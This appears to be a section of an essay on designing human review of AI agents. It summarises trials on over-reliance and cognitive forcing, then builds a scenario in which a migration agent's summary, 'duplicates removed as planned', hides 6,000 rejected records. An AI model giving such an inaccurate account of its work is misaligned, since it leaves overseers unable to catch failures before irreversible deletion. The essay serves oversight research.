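Later results vary. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites a trial with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In another trial it cites, people who saw only part of the AI's solution relied on its wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation. People who saw the whole solution relied on them even less, which doesn't fit well with the theory that withholding information makes people think.

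The same paper cites five experiments, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. This suggests that a review tool should make checking easier as well as make people pause. A reviewer who has to pause for 30 seconds in front of a 400-line trace may just wait out the time without checking it.

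*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a different criticism, that forcing designs still give people information only about the machine's preferred answer. It proposes presenting evidence on several possible answers without recommending any. This might suit overseers who keep changing their explanation but never reach the right one, provided the right one is among those presented.

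Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, ran the trial closest to agent review. They showed 214 people an AI's step-by-step plan for a writing task, along with its draft. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group then answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a control group answered none. Everyone rated how ready the plan and draft were before and after this stage, so the experiment recorded whether people revised a judgment, which most studies of agent review don't.

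People who answered the questions about assumptions revised their ratings more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The group that got the assumption questions also accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that got the what-if questions accepted the most. Only the difference between those two groups was significant, so neither kind of question clearly beat having no questions. The four groups reported about the same workload. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the people who got them did worse.

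According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. A second analysis seems to contradict this, because in its adjusted model those questions cut the odds of a correct verdict by more than half. That model may contain an error, since it ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the simple averages and also reverses which tasks were easier. Accidentally modeling wrong verdicts instead of right ones would explain both reversals, in which case the model would support the abstract. Ghosh and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and only a check of the data could settle it.

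Dropout may also have affected the results. The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, but only 45 finished in the group given questions about assumptions, compared with 60 in the control group. If the less patient people left, those who remained may have been more careful from the start. But 59 people finished in the group given both kinds of question, so the questions themselves did not obviously drive people away.

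### One stuck review, step by step

Suppose an agent is copying 200,000 customer records to a new database and will delete the old one when it finishes. The plan is to drop about 1,500 duplicates, but after an hour 6,000 records are missing from the new database. The overseer noticed the gap when it was small, attributed it to duplicates, and has kept that explanation as the gap has grown. The agent's summary reads "duplicates removed as planned". In fact, the new database is rejecting every record whose date is in an old format, and the log contains the error messages.

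A simple rule could detect that 6,000 is far more than 1,500. It needs no sensors on the overseer's body and would raise fewer false alerts than the detectors that do. The tool then lets the current batch finish and pauses the agent. It hides the summary and shows one finding instead, such as "The new database rejected 6,000 records. None of 20 chosen at random was a duplicate." Below the finding is an instruction, such as "Check the rejected records", because the pilots in the fog responded better when told what to do. The overseer can look at the 20 records in a minute or two.

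Meanwhile, a second reviewer gets the task, the plan and the full trace, but not the agent's summary or the first overseer's opinion. The tool should also withhold the finding about the 20 records at first, because showing a reviewer only the strongest evidence against a run effectively tells them what someone suspects. The reviewer records how likely the run is to be failing, and why, before comparing assessments with the first overseer.

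| Step | Closest test so far | What nobody in that test tried |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | The robot stood still while its operator read an explanation | Pausing without the rest of the help |
| Hide the summary | Blacking out an instrument, with messages, got 9 of 12 pilots to turn back | Hiding text that people have already read and remember |
| Show the strongest contrary evidence | Pilots and robot operators received a correct explanation | Evidence chosen by software that could be wrong |
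| Ask someone who hasn't heard the first verdict | A first diagnosis swayed skin pathologists | Reviewing an agent's run |

The robot experiment combined the first three steps to increase people's trust in the machine, but here the same steps have to reduce the overseer's trust in it.

Hiding the summary is probably the weakest step, because an overseer who has read "duplicates removed as planned" can go on believing it after it is hidden. The pilots needed the blacked-out instrument continuously to find the airport, so they could not carry on as before without it. The evidence about the 20 records probably helps more, if it is correct. If it is wrong, it could lead an overseer to abandon a sound judgment, so the tool should show how it chose the records and let the overseer draw another 20. Changing the presentation alone is unlikely to be enough, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues'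 redesigned trace made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

An organisation that reviews many runs could test which review steps matter by omitting one at random from each review and recording how often overseers revise their judgment, both when the agent is failing and when it is fine. If it measured only the failing runs, any step that makes overseers more suspicious would look useful.

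### When the overseer already knows

Suppose instead that the overseer has read the error messages and knows that the records are missing. The migration is due tonight, a delay would be embarrassing, and last week's backup probably contains most of the records, so the overseer takes a gamble. Neither hiding the summary nor showing the rejected records will tell them anything new. The two pilots who deliberately flew on into the fog had received the same messages as the nine who turned back.

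More evidence does little because this overseer has already accepted the risk, like the one in the introductory example who was 90% sure of failure but continued because of a deadline. If that overseer's personal loss from pausing is equivalent to 5, a fifth anomaly would not stop them, because it raises the expected loss from continuing only from 4.5 to 4.8. Reducing the loss from pausing to 1, for instance by moving the deadline or not counting pauses against the reviewer, would change the decision immediately.

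A lucky outcome can make people more willing to take a similar risk again. In an earlier part of his thesis, Walmsley asked 300 pilots to judge flights in doubtful weather. All saw the same forecasts but read different outcomes. He asked whether they could safely make the same flight, on a nine-point scale where lower numbers meant more willingness. Pilots who read that the flights had landed safely averaged 4.2, those who were told no outcome averaged 4.8, and those who read about trouble averaged 5.4. An overseer who has approved several risky commands without harm is in a similar position to the pilots who read about safe landings.

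Dehais and colleagues point out that any measure that leaves the final decision to the operator is limited by what the operator decides. Limiting what one person can decide alone makes more sense against a deliberate gamble. The organisation could keep the old database for a week whatever the overseer thinks, or require someone who would not suffer from the delay to approve the deletion too. The second person needs the authority to refuse, which neither the flight engineer nor the nurse had in practice.

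### When stopping is dangerous

Pausing can itself cause harm. The captain of Flight 173 kept circling to give the cabin crew time to prepare, and the delay used up the fuel. Stopping an agent halfway through moving payments between accounts may leave them in neither account, and holding an agent for review while it is shutting an intruder out of a network gives the intruder more time. In both cases, pausing a healthy agent can do as much damage as a failing agent would.

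In the introductory example, the threshold for pausing was 20%, which is the loss from pausing (1) divided by the loss from letting a failing agent run (5). If stopping in the middle of a transfer carries a loss of 4, the threshold rises to 80%. An overseer who is 60% sure that something is wrong should then let the transfer finish, and a tool that always pauses at 20% would do harm by interrupting it.

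Designers can lower the threshold again by deciding in advance where an agent can stop safely. In the database case, letting the current batch finish takes perhaps two minutes and leaves both databases in order. The tool could also block only the deletion and let the copying continue. If nearly all of the loss would come from deleting the old database, and keeping it overnight adds a loss of only 0.1, blocking the deletion is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 2%.
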